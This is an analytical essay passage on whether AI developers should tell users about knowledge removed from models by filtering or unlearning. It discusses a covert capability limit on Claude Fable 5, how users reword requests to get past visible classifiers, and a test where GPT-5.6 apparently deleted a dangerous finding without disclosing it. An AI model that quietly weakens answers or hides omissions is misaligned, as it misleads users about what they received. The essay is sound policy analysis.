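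People are sometimes very good at drawing conclusions from what is left out. If a letter of recommendation praises only an applicant's manners and punctuality, the employer concludes that the applicant isn't much good at the job. *James is polite and punctual (and useless)* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2013) explains this effect, in which weak praise lowers a reader's opinion, as an implicit argument from ignorance. The reader notices that critical evidence is missing and infers that it would have been unfavourable.

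Like Grice's holidaymaker, the employer knows what information to expect. The readers in Gehlbach and colleagues' study had no similar sense of what an article about a school's water supply should include. This difference may be the main reason the evidence seems to conflict.

By this standard, the student is better placed to notice the gap than someone who asks a broader question. She asked specifically about transmission between mammals, so an attentive reader could notice that the answer is about birds and doesn't mention whether anyone has studied transmission between mammals. Someone who asked only for an overview of avian influenza would have no such clue. The earlier claim that the student would take the short answer as complete is therefore plausible but not certain, and it depends on how well the answer appears to address her question.

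What a user can infer also depends on how the model withholds information. A refusal is easy to see and may even give her evidence about the science. Suppose a model refuses 30% of the time when hazardous research on a question exists and 10% of the time when it doesn't. A user who thought there was a 50% chance that such research existed should raise her estimate to 75% after a refusal. A shortened answer is harder to recognise, because she would need to know how long the full one would have been. A fabricated answer such as "the virus cannot pass from one mammal to another" is the hardest to recognise, because she has apparently received a direct answer and sees no silence to interpret. She then has to judge whether a confident statement is true, which Steyvers and colleagues' participants found difficult.

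Studies of how removed knowledge affects users should therefore count refusals, shortened answers and false answers separately. A developer that reported only its refusal rate would cover only the omissions that users can already see. If it then retrained the model to refuse less often, the reported rate would improve, but some of those refusals might have become omissions that nobody notices. The unlearned models that almost never rejected a question would score very well by this measure.

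### Testing readers of a filtered model

The studies of guessing games, school mergers and trivia questions apply to the student's case only by analogy. A direct test would take two models that differ only in whether the developer filtered one subject, and show their answers to people who don't know that subject. The subject should be harmless, as medicine was in Rathi and Radford's work, so that the researchers could tell everyone the truth afterwards. In a simpler version, experts would write the answers instead, with and without a well-known finding. This would give the researchers more control, but it wouldn't show whether real filtered models produce answers like these.

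Researchers could ask each participant how likely it is that a certain finding exists and compare the answer with the correct probability, but they would have to ask about both a filtered subject and one that the developer had left alone. With the figures used earlier, a participant who draws no conclusion from silence stays at 50%, which is almost exactly right for a filtered subject. If researchers asked only about that subject, they could mistake her for a careful reasoner who had allowed for the filter.

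| Reader | After silence on an unfiltered subject | After silence on a filtered subject |
|---|---|---|
| Draws no conclusion from silence | 50% | 50% |
| Trusts silence on every subject | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| Knows which subject the developer removed | 9.5% | 48.6% |

If a model's silence misleads users, most people who are not shown a notice will resemble the middle row. If most resemble the top row instead, they are not forming false beliefs about what scientists have studied, and the complaint against developers would have to rest on users' failure to look further.

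Asking people about a finding also makes them think of it, much as Enke's hint did. Gehlbach and colleagues avoided a similar problem by never asking the same people to rate the first article and then read a second, which might have made them suspect a trick. A test with a filtered model could likewise ask some participants for probabilities and only observe the rest. The observed participants would write a short report with a search engine and an encyclopedia available, and the researchers would record whether they opened either one before finishing.

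Some participants would read a general notice beforehand that the developer had removed a named subject, and others would see a notice beside the answer. Enke's results suggest that the notice beside the answer would work better. Some questions should be about findings that don't exist, because a notice could do harm by leading people to believe in imaginary research.

The experiment needn't be large. Suppose people's estimates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, which is a guess. Then about 140 people per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 10 points between two groups, at the 5% significance level. For a filtered subject, the second and third rows of the table differ by 39 points. Real readers will be less consistent than the ones in the table, but if undisclosed gaps mislead people on anything like that scale, a study of this size should detect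 it.

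## Whether telling users weakens the safeguard

A notice beside the answer would reach the student while she is deciding whether to keep looking, which is when a hint helped the players in Enke's guessing game. But someone trying to get around a safeguard would also see the notice and might learn from it. Anthropic faced this problem in June 2026, when it released a model called Claude Fable 5 with several visible limits and one hidden one. It gave up the hidden limit within two days. The dispute was about abilities that the model had and Anthropic held back, so it bears only indirectly on filtering. The case is still useful because Anthropic explained why it had hidden the limit, which developers seldom do.

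### Two kinds of limit in one model

Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same underlying model. According to its *System Card* (2026), Anthropic released Mythos 5 only to vetted partners and Fable 5 to the general public with extra safeguards.

Anthropic said in its launch announcement of 9 June that these safeguards covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing model). When a classifier detected a request in one of these areas, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answered instead, and the user saw a message about the switch. In Anthropic's early data, this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

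The announcement did not mention a further limit, on help with building the most advanced language models. Anthropic has since rewritten the part of the system card that described it, but *Thoughts on Claude Fable’s silent safeguards* (2026), an essay from the day after the launch, reproduces the original text. Fable still answered these requests itself, but Anthropic made the answers less useful without telling the user. The methods listed in the card included altering the user's prompt, pushing the model's activations in a chosen direction, and adding a small set of specially trained parameters. Anthropic estimated that the limit would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

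| | Cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation | Frontier model development, at launch |
|---|---|---|
| Model that answered | Claude Opus 4.8 | Fable 5, with reduced ability |
| What the user saw | A notice of the switch | An ordinary answer |
| Anthropic's estimate of frequency | Under 5% of sessions | About 0.03% of traffic |

Some press accounts confuse the two kinds of limit. *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the hidden limit as a silent switch to a less capable model, but the original card stated that "Fable 5 will not fall back to a different model." The difference matters because anyone can look up how well Opus 4.8 performs, while nobody outside Anthropic could do so for a deliberately weakened Fable.

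Anthropic said it imposed the limit because Fable might speed up other developers who lacked comparable safeguards, though the company was unsure how serious this risk was. Its terms of service already banned customers from using Claude to build competing models. A technical limit would also stop people who were willing to break the terms.

Anthropic described the limit on page 13 of its 319-page card. But in the announcement, which more people probably read, it promised to tell users about every switch to Opus. Anthropic disclosed the limit in the documentation but not beside the answer. A developer that only named a filtered subject in its model card would be doing much the same.

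### The backlash and the apology

Researchers found the passage within hours. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) collects their objections to both the secrecy and the limit itself. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models, was appalled at losing access to the best models "in an under the table fashion". Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on technology policy, wrote that this "secret sabotage" made it easier to argue that AI safety was hype to justify monopoly.

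Jeremy Howard, who heads the research group Fast AI, objected instead that Anthropic would keep using its own best model for frontier research while hindering everyone else, widening the imbalance of power. Behnam Neyshabur, who used to work at Anthropic, thought that concentrating these abilities would slow science. A notice beside each answer wouldn't have satisfied either of them.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* makes the most detailed case against the secrecy. Anthropic's earlier classifiers often flagged harmless requests, and complaints from users who saw this happen helped the company improve them, but users can't complain about mistakes that are hidden from them. Anthropic could also have widened a hidden limit later without outsiders noticing, since users who saw the model get worse wouldn't have known why. The essay's author asked friends who do safety research whether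 their own work would trigger the limit. Almost none could tell, and they hesitated to use Fable as a result. The estimate of 0.03% doesn't count such people, who lost confidence in the model whether or not the limit ever affected them.

Late on 10 June, Anthropic announced that it would make the limit visible. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces its statements, in which the company calls the hidden limit "the wrong tradeoff" and apologises for it. Requests for help with frontier model development would now go to Opus 4.8, and users would be notified each time, as with biology requests. Willison was pleased about the notice but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

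Anthropic revised the system card on 11 June to match. The new version also covers requests that software sends directly to Fable rather than through Anthropic's apps. By default, the system blocks the request and returns a reason. The software's developers can see this reason, but their customers see it only if the developers choose to display it.

### Why a hidden limit can be narrower

In the explanation Willison reproduces, Anthropic says visible safeguards have to be robust because people can probe them, and making them robust takes time. It says invisible safeguards can be narrower, so it could release the model quickly and expected very few false positives (harmless requests that a classifier flags by mistake).

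Users who see a notice know that the classifier blocked their request, so they can reword it and try again. Programs can do this automatically, many times over. The essay mentions a recent demonstration by the UK's AI Security Institute in which such a program found ways past Anthropic's classifiers. If a classifier blocks little beyond the dangerous requests, a small change in wording may be enough to get a dangerous request through. The developer can guard against this by blocking a wider range of requests, so that one that only just gets through is probably harmless, but the classifier then blocks many harmless requests too.

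Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) calls this extra band a safety margin. It contains requests that the classifier blocks even though they are very likely harmless. A hidden limit needs a smaller margin because the person probing it doesn't get a clear signal after each attempt.

This is a reasonable account of why visible safeguards tend to be broad, but Anthropic's apology says only that they have to be robust. A developer could achieve that with a wide margin or by spending longer improving the classifier. With more time, Anthropic might have produced a limit that was both visible and narrow, so part of what it gained by hiding the limit was an earlier release.

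We can't work out from the published estimates how much wider the visible limits were, because one is 5% of sessions and the other is 0.03% of traffic, and because far more people ask about biology than about building frontier models.

Even if a hidden limit makes fewer mistakes, each one may do more harm. mkotlikov points out in *Fable 5 Considered Harmful* that a user can recover from a mistaken refusal by finding another route, but can't detect a silent reduction in quality. Suppose a broad visible limit wrongly catches 1,000 harmless requests and a narrow hidden one wrongly catches 100. The hidden limit is better for harmless users only if each of its mistakes does less than ten times as much harm. A programmer who sees a notice might lose a few minutes, while one who unknowingly receives worse code might build on it for weeks, which would easily be more than ten times as harmful. Nobody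 outside Anthropic could check the claim that there would be few mistakes, because the people affected wouldn't have known to report them.

### How long a hidden limit stays hidden

Suppose, hypothetically, that Fable normally succeeds at 90% of some kind of programming task and a hidden limit reduces this to 70%. With a visible notice, the user would know about the limit after one request. Without one, he could infer almost nothing from a single failure, since the model fails one time in ten even at full strength. He would need to try about 60 tasks that might trigger the limit and about 60 equally difficult ones that don't to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level.

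That is a real obstacle for a program that needs feedback after each of thousands of attempts. It matters much less to a rival laboratory that only wants to know whether the limit applies to its work, because the laboratory can run 120 tests, while a doctoral student with one bug to fix won't run any. A commenter on the essay made a similar objection, predicting that Chinese developers would work out the pattern in a few hours, while ordinary people without the resources or expertise would never know the limit had affected them. Another commenter doubted that it would be so easy for someone who had never seen the model at full strength. That seems fair, because finding equally difficult tasks for comparison could be harder than running them.

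Users may also detect hidden limits from their effects on the model. Anthropic's system card reports that early prototypes of this limit caused repeated reasoning failures, which a user might have noticed, but the company launched a later version.

The essay raises a question that Anthropic's apology doesn't address. If hidden limits are harder to probe, why not use them for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do more damage? One possible answer is that a weakened reply still gives some help, and a developer worried about a biological weapon would rather its best model gave none. Another is that a quietly worsened answer about a medicine could injure someone. Either way, Anthropic chose visible limits for the areas where it described the gravest risks of misuse, which suggests it didn't think telling users would ruin the protection.

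### What visible limits cost biologists

Anthropic launched Fable with almost all biology questions blocked, knowing that this would frustrate people with legitimate reasons to ask. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that asking "What is protein?" the day after the launch triggered a switch to Opus. A day or so later, Fable answered the same question normally.

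Anthropic argues in its defence that harmless and dangerous biology can look alike. To make a live vaccine, for example, scientists have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from work on snake venom components that make a victim's blood pressure crash. An attacker can claim to be doing this kind of research. The company says that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the model by weeks or months.

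On 7 August, Anthropic introduced a new classifier, after consulting internal and external experts, rewriting the rules for what it should catch, and retraining it. In the company's own tests, this reduced biology-related switches to another model by about 85%, though the figure doesn't show how many of the remaining switches involved harmless questions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to another model, by then Claude Opus 5, and Anthropic acknowledged that professional biologists couldn't yet use Fable for their research.

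The essay's argument about complaints predicts this sort of improvement, since users could see the mistakes and object. But it isn't clear how much the complaints contributed. Anthropic keeps 30 days of traffic from its most capable models, partly to identify false positives, so it could have found some of the mistakes without complaints. It could have checked a hidden limit for mistakes in the same way, although it would have been under less pressure to do so.

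Biologists ran into refusals on ordinary questions in July 2026 and again in September. In one comparison, the user saw the refusal and turned to other models. Such a refusal is a nuisance, and it may be a serious one for someone who needs the best model and has no good alternative, but the user knew there was something to work around. If the same model had instead given a poor answer with no notice of the restriction, it might simply have looked bad at biology in the comparison.

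A reader of *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* described a similar experience after Anthropic made the last limit visible. The conversation switched from Fable to Opus 4.8 while the reader was checking some doubtful mathematics in a machine learning paper. The reader said that the work was of high quality and that only the notice had revealed the switch. The fallback seems to have done little harm in this case, but the reader's account also suggests that users can't count on noticing a drop in quality themselves.

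The student's question about avian influenza would probably still trigger a switch because it concerns virology. She would learn that a less capable model had written her answer, but not whether research on transmission between mammals exists. She might reasonably wonder why a question from her coursework had set off a safeguard. If the same notice had appeared when she asked what protein was, she might have stopped paying attention to it. A broad visible limit therefore reduces users' access to the best model and may also make its notices less informative.

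### Leaving out a danger and saying so

A model can leave dangerous information out of an answer and still disclose the omission to the reader. In a November 2026 test, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 left a dangerous finding out of 93% of its reports and deleted it in 57% of episodes. Other models that deleted the finding disclosed the deletion.

Someone who reads one of those other models' statements doesn't get the finding either, but she knows the record is incomplete, so she can ask a colleague about it or decide not to rely on the report. An attacker who read the statement would also learn that there had been a dangerous finding to delete, which is a small instance of what Bostrom calls an attention hazard. How much this matters depends on how precisely the model describes what it deleted, and "I removed one result because it could be misused" reveals very little.

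The test shows that a model can omit material and still disclose the omission, at least when it has the material in front of it. The test is weaker evidence about a filtered model, which has no finding to omit, so any notice would have to come from the developer.

### What a notice gives away when the knowledge is gone

A person who gets past one of Fable's classifiers gains access to everything the model can do in the area it covers. Each notice helps him find a request that the classifier doesn't recognise. If virology has been successfully filtered out of a model, rewording the question gains him nothing. He might find exactly which topics were removed, but the model has no knowledge of them to reveal.

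This weakens Anthropic's argument for secrecy as applied to filtering. The company needed a wide margin because people may try to cross a line they can see, but a notice about filtered knowledge doesn't mark such a line. A developer could show the notice on too many answers or too few without making the model more dangerous. A misplaced notice would still misinform users, but the developer wouldn't have to choose between informing users and stopping attackers.

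That conclusion holds fully only if the filter removed everything. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, two thirds of the model's margin over guessing remained after filtering. Someone probing such a model might find the remaining knowledge, and notices on individual answers could help them locate it. An unlearned model is more exposed, because further training can often restore what it lost. A person with access to the model's parameters could learn from a notice that there was something to recover. Many developers would also keep a classifier running on top of a filter, and users could probe any notice from the classifier just as they could probe Fable's.

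Another argument for silence doesn't depend on probing. A notice that sends the student to the library might also send an attacker to a better source, while an attacker who doesn't know about the gap may waste time on a model that can't help him. The laboratory trial that Rodriguez and colleagues reanalysed gives this some support, because the novices in it made lasting mistakes. A novice attacker might be just as slow to notice that a filtered model had left something out.

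Silence would waste the student's time too, and there are many more students than attackers. An attacker also has a stronger reason to keep checking, because his plan has to work in practice, and he can easily put the same question to several models. Silence might still delay a careless attacker by days or weeks, though nobody seems to have measured this. A developer that relied on that delay would be treating its users' false beliefs as part of the safeguard.

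### What secrecy protects if people can infer the removed subjects

A virologist can find an undisclosed gap in a model's knowledge of virology far more easily than a student can, so secrecy about a removed subject is most effective at hiding the gap from people who know least about that subject.

Non-experts might also discover what a model is missing. Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, report that unlearned models can reveal which topics were removed, although they tested small sets of facts rather than hazardous science. Filtered models may behave differently, but a developer that doesn't disclose an unlearned subject shouldn't count on it staying hidden from a determined attacker.

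If attackers can infer the subject, refusing to name it offers little protection. It may slow down people who don't bother to look, and it avoids drawing attention to the subject, though that risk is small for one as obvious as virology. Keeping details secret, such as the blocklist or the removed documents, still offers some protection. But the student has almost no use for those details, since she only needs to know that the model's silence about virology isn't evidence.

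Secrecy also damages trust when it fails. Fable's hidden limit affected a tiny share of traffic, and Anthropic had described it in a public system card, yet researchers who couldn't tell whether it applied to them began to doubt the model's other answers. A developer that removed a subject without disclosing it anywhere would probably face the same suspicion if users found out, and it would have no earlier disclosure to cite.

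## What developers disclose now about removed knowledge

A developer can mention a removed subject in a technical paper, a model card, the page where people download or open the model, or the model's own answers. The clearest statements so far are in papers and model cards, which the student asking about avian influenza is unlikely to read. Developers usually name the subject there, but it is harder to find out how much knowledge of it remains in the model.

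### OpenAI's sentence about gpt-oss

In August 2025, OpenAI released two models that anyone can download and run, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states, in a short section on training data, that OpenAI "filtered the data for harmful content in pre-training, especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". OpenAI reused filters from GPT-4o, an earlier model. A later passage adds chemical, radiological and nuclear material to the filter's scope. The two passages give the filter's rough purpose but not what share of the documents it removed or how much harmless text was removed with them.

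Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) report in a companion paper, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, that OpenAI also cut several collections of biology-related text to about half their size. The card's section on training data does not mention this. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without this cut. The two did about equally well on general tests, and gpt-oss was no worse at biology than its general scores would predict.

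This is not very surprising, because recall tends to rise with the logarithm of the number of documents that mention a fact. Halving the documents should therefore only slightly reduce recall of facts that many of them mention. The comparison also can't isolate the filter's effect if o4-mini's training text went through the same filter, which seems likely because OpenAI had built it for an older model.

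A biologist who reads the card carefully might even conclude from the sentence about the filter that gpt-oss knows little about viruses, and she would probably be wrong. OpenAI reports that every model it compared scored above the human average of 40% on a test about troubleshooting virology experiments, although some of them could search the web. She would learn more from test scores on the removed subject, with and without the filter, than from the word "filtered". O'Brien and colleagues published such scores for their own models, but training a second model for comparison is expensive.

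### What gpt-oss can tell a user about itself

OpenAI's card includes a sample system message, the standing instructions that a model receives before the user's question. The message gives the model its name, the current date and its knowledge cutoff of June 2024, but doesn't mention the filter. If someone asks about recent news, the model can explain that its knowledge stops in June 2024, but it has no similar information to use when the student asks about influenza. It also could not have learned about the filter from the card during pretraining, because OpenAI published the card 14 months after the cutoff.

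OpenAI might have taught the model about the filter later in training, and any company that runs gpt-oss can mention the filter in the model's instructions. The sample message accompanies a question about the weather in San Francisco and mainly illustrates the format. Still, OpenAI included one known limit of the model's knowledge in that message and did not mention the filter.

The card also reports how gpt-oss handles questions it can't answer. On SimpleQA, a set of about 4,000 short factual questions, the larger model got 16.8% right and 78.2% wrong without web access, so it declined to answer only about 5%. On questions about people, it got 29.8% right and 49.1% wrong, and declined to answer about 21%. OpenAI attributes the errors to the models' size, since smaller models contain less knowledge about the world.

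These questions aren't about the removed subject. But gpt-oss often guesses at them, and unlike the models in the earlier experiments, it is a released chat model whose developer filtered its training data. When Wallace and colleagues gave it a set of long, openly dangerous questions about creating biological threats, it scored zero because it refused them. The student's question lies somewhere between a trivia quiz and a request for help with a weapon, so she might get either a refusal or a guess.

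### How Evo 2's disclosure gets lost

Evo 2 learns from DNA instead of text. A scientist gives it a genetic sequence, and it scores how plausible the sequence looks or writes a continuation. The Arc Institute, a research organisation in California, led its development. In a long preprint, *Genome modeling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2*, Brixi, Durrant and colleagues state more than once that they left the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes out of the training data. They explain that they were releasing the model openly and didn't want it to help anyone design dangerous human viruses.

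When they tested Evo 2, it was bad at predicting the next letter in these viruses' genomes. Its scores did not correlate with how well mutated viral proteins worked, and when the team tried to make it write human viral proteins, the output was effectively random. The team also warns that further training might undo the protection. Readers therefore learn what the developers removed, why, and what the model can't do. The main weakness in this account is that we can't tell how much of the poor performance the exclusion caused, because, as *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* points out, there is no unfiltered Evo 2 for comparison.

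The exclusion is also broader than the reason for it. Eukaryotes include plants, insects and fungi, so it affects researchers who study tomato viruses too. They would learn this from the preprint, but they might never read it.

A blog post by the chip company NVIDIA, some of whose researchers worked on Evo 2, lists "Viruses of Eukaryotes excluded" in a table of the model's features. The model card that NVIDIA (2025) publishes on the page where people can try the model does not mention the exclusion. Much of the card's description of the training data matches the preprint almost word for word, including a paragraph about an older dataset, but the card lacks that paragraph's final sentence, which states that the dataset leaves out viruses of eukaryotes.

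The card describes Evo 2 as a model for "all domains of life". This is accurate, because biologists don't place viruses in any of the three domains. But the card also lists viruses that infect bacteria among the sources, so a reader could easily assume that other viruses are included too. This may not have been intended, as someone probably cut a sentence that looked minor while shortening a long document.

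Arc Institute's download page for the model, *Evo 2*, also does not mention the exclusion, though it refers the tomato researcher to the paper and the code. The abstract of *Genome modelling and design across all domains of life with Evo 2* (2026), the version of the paper published in *Nature*, does not mention it either.

People who repeat the disclosure sometimes change it. The public announcement, Arc Institute's *AI can now model and design the genetic code*, says the excluded material was pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms. That would include bacteria, but Brixi and colleagues report excluding only viruses, and they tested the model on the genomes of the bacteria that cause tuberculosis and gonorrhoea. An article on governing biological models, *The time window before biological AI spreads*, says the exclusion covered viruses that can infect human cells, which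 is too narrow. A doctor who read the announcement might think Evo 2 had learned nothing about tuberculosis, and the tomato researcher could conclude from the article that it had learned about her virus.

Evo 2 can't display a warning to either of them, because it produces only DNA and numbers. An expert might still notice a problem, since the model's probabilities show how badly it predicts a viral genome. A block is easier to notice, because a scientist who runs into it finds out at once that there is a limit. For example, the website for the protein model AlphaFold 3 doesn't allow predictions for certain viral proteins, according to *Protein Set Transformer*, a paper about another biological model.

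### Naming the subject and knowing the effect

ESM3-open is the public version of a model that works with proteins. Its developers removed viral sequences and select agents, which are pathogens and toxins that the US government regulates, from its training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* reports that this made the model substantially worse at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins, with little change for other proteins. Unlike the Evo 2 preprint, this account covers the filter's effects on both the abilities it was meant to weaken and those it was meant to preserve.

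| | gpt-oss | Evo 2 | ESM3-open | O'Brien and colleagues' models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named subject | Hazardous biosecurity knowledge, among other harmful content | Viruses that infect eukaryotes | Viral sequences and select agents | Knowledge that WMDP-Bio measures |
| Information about the amount | No share given alongside the statement | The remaining training data are public | Described as a large set of viral proteins | Share of documents removed at each stage |
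| Effect on the subject | Not measured separately from the halving of biology text | Results on human viruses close to random | Much worse predictions for viral mutations | About chance on the harder test |
| Effect on other knowledge | No comparison with an unfiltered version | No comparison with an unfiltered version | Little change for other proteins | Little change on general tests |
| Notice from the model | None in the sample system message | None, since it produces DNA and scores | None, since it isn't a chatbot | None, since it has no conversational training |

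Even a precise statement of what a developer removed can mislead people about what the model lost. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* compares models trained for the study with and without viral proteins. Each model ranked mutations by how harmful they were likely to be, and the paper reports how well the rankings correlated with laboratory measurements, with 1 being a perfect match. In the largest model, removing all viral proteins lowered the average correlation on 31 viral tests by 0.124. The drop was 0.342 over six tests for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, but only 0.018 over nine tests for the family that includes influenza.

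"We removed viral proteins" would be an accurate notice for both families. An HIV researcher who read it would be right to distrust the model, but the filter barely changed these predictions for influenza, probably because the model would have learned little about influenza anyway. On a related test, the researchers found that the filter did more damage to the virus families that the unfiltered model handled better. The influenza predictions may therefore be unreliable even without the filter. It would be risky to apply these figures to chatbots, which learn from prose, but a developer that names a removed subject can't assume that the filter affected all parts of it equally.

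### Model cards that don't mention a filter

OpenAI says it filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data. But Stella Biderman, who heads EleutherAI and worked on *Deep Ignorance*, complained in August 2025 that outsiders generally can't tell which companies do this. "They are incredibly secretive, and don't really tell you anything," she told Goldman (2025), in *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons?*. She thought companies avoid describing their pretraining because of competition and the risk of copyright claims. Neither reason concerns biosecurity, so a company might not disclose its filter even if it saw no danger in doing so.

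If a model card doesn't mention a filter, the developer might not have used one or might have left it out of the card. It is hard to tell which, just as it is hard to tell why a model doesn't mention a piece of research. *The time window before biological AI spreads* makes the related point that when outsiders can't inspect datasets, they are left uncertain about what a model can do.

The word "filtering" can also mislead. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* states that developers of widely used models commonly filter out dual-use information, and cites reports on Meta's Llama 3 and Google's Gemma 3 among its examples. Those reports describe filters for material such as unsafe content and personal information. Nearly every developer filters out material of that kind, so a user who reads that a model's data was filtered has no reason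 to think that part of virology is missing.

Model cards also tend to describe data better than they explain what it means for users. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compared ten cards with 26 guidelines on AI ethics. The cards consistently gave information about data, training and test results. They seldom explained what affects a model's accuracy in use, and they tended not to address user autonomy. The sample is small, and earlier studies had praised five of the ten cards, so the average card may be worse. The study doesn't show whether the largest companies do better.

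### Rules for a model that withholds something

Developers have written rules for what a model should do when it won't give a full answer. OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, treats deliberately withholding information as a form of lying when that information would materially change the user's understanding. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets similar rules. Claude may decline all or part of a task without giving its reasons, but it should be open about not helping fully. It shouldn't give a deliberately weakened answer while implying that it is doing its best. It should also be willing to tell users what it can't help with, so they can look elsewhere.

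That last rule is almost exactly what the student needs. If Claude knew about the research on transmission between mammals and chose to leave it out, then under the constitution it should tell her there was something it wouldn't cover.

OpenAI's "safe completions" training, introduced with GPT-5 in August 2025, makes such cases more common. Earlier training pushed models to either answer or refuse. The newer method rewards the most helpful answer that stays within the safety rules, so a question on a sensitive subject may get a general explanation without the practical details. OpenAI also wants its models to be open about refusals. But because the training scores answers for safety and helpfulness, a short, accurate overview might score well on both even if nothing indicates that details were left out.

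All these rules concern a choice the model makes. A filtered model has nothing to withhold, so its answer about wild birds and poultry breaks none of them. Rules about expressing uncertainty don't help much either, since every sentence in that answer is true. It is less clear whether the rules on withholding apply to an unlearned model with suppressed knowledge, because it may be unable to use or detect that knowledge.

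The rules also don't bind the developer when it acts on the model from outside. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 describes a hidden limit that weakened the model's answers in a way Claude is supposed to avoid under its constitution. But Anthropic imposed the limit, and Claude may not have known about it. Filtering is similar, since the developer removes training data before there is a model to follow any rule.

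The developer could bring filtered subjects under the existing rules by telling the model which subjects were filtered. For example, the system message could include the line "Your training data left out most research on dual-use virology." The model would still lack that knowledge, but it would have been told of a limit that bears on the student's question. An answer that didn't mention this limit would then look much more like the withholding that the Model Spec and the constitution forbid. Researchers would have to test whether a model applies such a line to the right questions.

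### What the law asks developers to describe

Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of new general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's template for this summary mainly covers sources, such as public datasets, licensed data, websites, user data and text generated by other models. It also calls for a general description of how the developer avoided or removed content that is illegal under EU law. Published papers on how influenza spreads are legal, so a developer that deleted all of them could complete the template without saying so, although it could choose to disclose the deletion.

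The EU's code of practice for these models, which developers sign voluntarily, includes a documentation form that goes further. In it, developers describe how they processed the data, including any filtering, and how they detected unsuitable sources. The AI Act requires developers to give companies that build on a model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, with an exception for some open models. A removed subject is surely a limitation. But the form is for those companies and, on request, for regulators. The code only encourages signatories to consider publishing the information. A company that runs a study assistant might therefore learn about the missing virology, but these provisions wouldn't require it to tell the student.

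California's AB 2013 comes closest to requiring a public statement about removed knowledge. Since January 2026, developers of generative AI have had to post a high-level summary of their training datasets online. The summary must cover whether the developer cleaned, processed or otherwise modified the datasets, and for what purpose. On a plain reading, a developer that deleted virology papers to prevent misuse has to mention it. But a sentence such as "We filtered our data for quality and safety" might well be enough, because the law doesn't require developers to say which subjects they removed, how much they removed or what the model can no longer do.

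These rules mostly call for descriptions of what went into a model, and even a detailed description may not reveal what developers took out. NVIDIA's card for Evo 2 gives the number of genomes from each source and describes how the developers removed duplicates. A virologist might notice from the list that human viruses are absent, but a reader without that training has no reason to look for them.

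A summary of training data can mislead users about a model that has undergone unlearning. If a developer trains a model on thousands of virology papers and then makes it unlearn the subject, an accurate summary will still include the papers. A user who reads it will have good reason to think that the model knows virology. When the model doesn't mention something, she will be more confident that there is nothing to mention than if she hadn't read the summary. To prevent this, a duty to report removals would have to cover changes to the trained model as well as documents deleted before training.

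## Proposals for flagging removed subjects in answers and documentation

Developers could flag a removed subject in a model's documentation, its answers, or both. Documentation is the easier place to start, because the developer writes it once and doesn't have to work out which answers the removal changed. Two widely used forms already have fields for data and its limits, but neither has one for removed subjects.

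### What the standard forms ask

In *Datasheets for Datasets*, Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed that every machine learning dataset come with a sheet like those for electronic components, which describe how each component behaves and what it is good for. The dataset's creators would answer questions about why they made it, what it contains, how they processed it and which uses suit it.

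One question on the form is whether any information is missing from individual entries, and why, but the instructions exclude "intentionally removed information". Other questions are more relevant to removed subjects. If a dataset isn't representative of the larger collection it came from, the creators should explain why, and the form gives withheld entries as a possible reason. They should also describe any processing, including "removal of instances", and anything about the dataset that might affect future uses. A developer that answered these questions fully would disclose a biosecurity filter, but a less forthcoming one could write only that it had removed duplicates and unsuitable documents.

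The form also has a question about whether the creators kept the raw data and where others can get it. A developer with a biosecurity filter shouldn't link to the raw data, because anyone who also had the filtered data could compare the two and recover the removed documents without having to search for them.

Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, designed a companion form of one or two pages for the finished model. They wanted developers to report test results separately for different groups and conditions, since an average can hide a serious failure. The section on unsuitable uses was inspired by warning labels on food and toys. Developers can also use it to recommend an alternative, such as a colour image classifier when their own model handles only black-and-white images. They could refer the student with the avian influenza question to a better source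 in the same way. The form requires less detail about training data, and because the data may be proprietary, Mitchell and colleagues accept basic information where full information isn't possible.

Published cards often fall short even of this. Puhlfürß and colleagues found that almost all the cards they examined described intended uses, but fewer discussed limitations, and none explained the trade-offs between competing goals. A biosecurity filter is such a trade-off, since the developer gives up some of the model's knowledge in exchange for safety.

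### A field for removed subjects

The table sketches a field for removed subjects, filled in for an imaginary chatbot. It extends the two forms and isn't a published proposal.

| Entry | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Purpose | To make the model less useful to someone planning a biological attack |
| Subject | Research on making viruses more transmissible or more harmful |
| Method | A keyword blocklist followed by a classifier, before training |
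| Share removed | 4% of documents, of which about 70% were harmless in a hand-checked sample |
| Measured loss on neighbouring subjects | General virology 40%, vaccines 15%, animal health 10%, cell biology 1% |
| Where to look instead | Public health agencies and university libraries |

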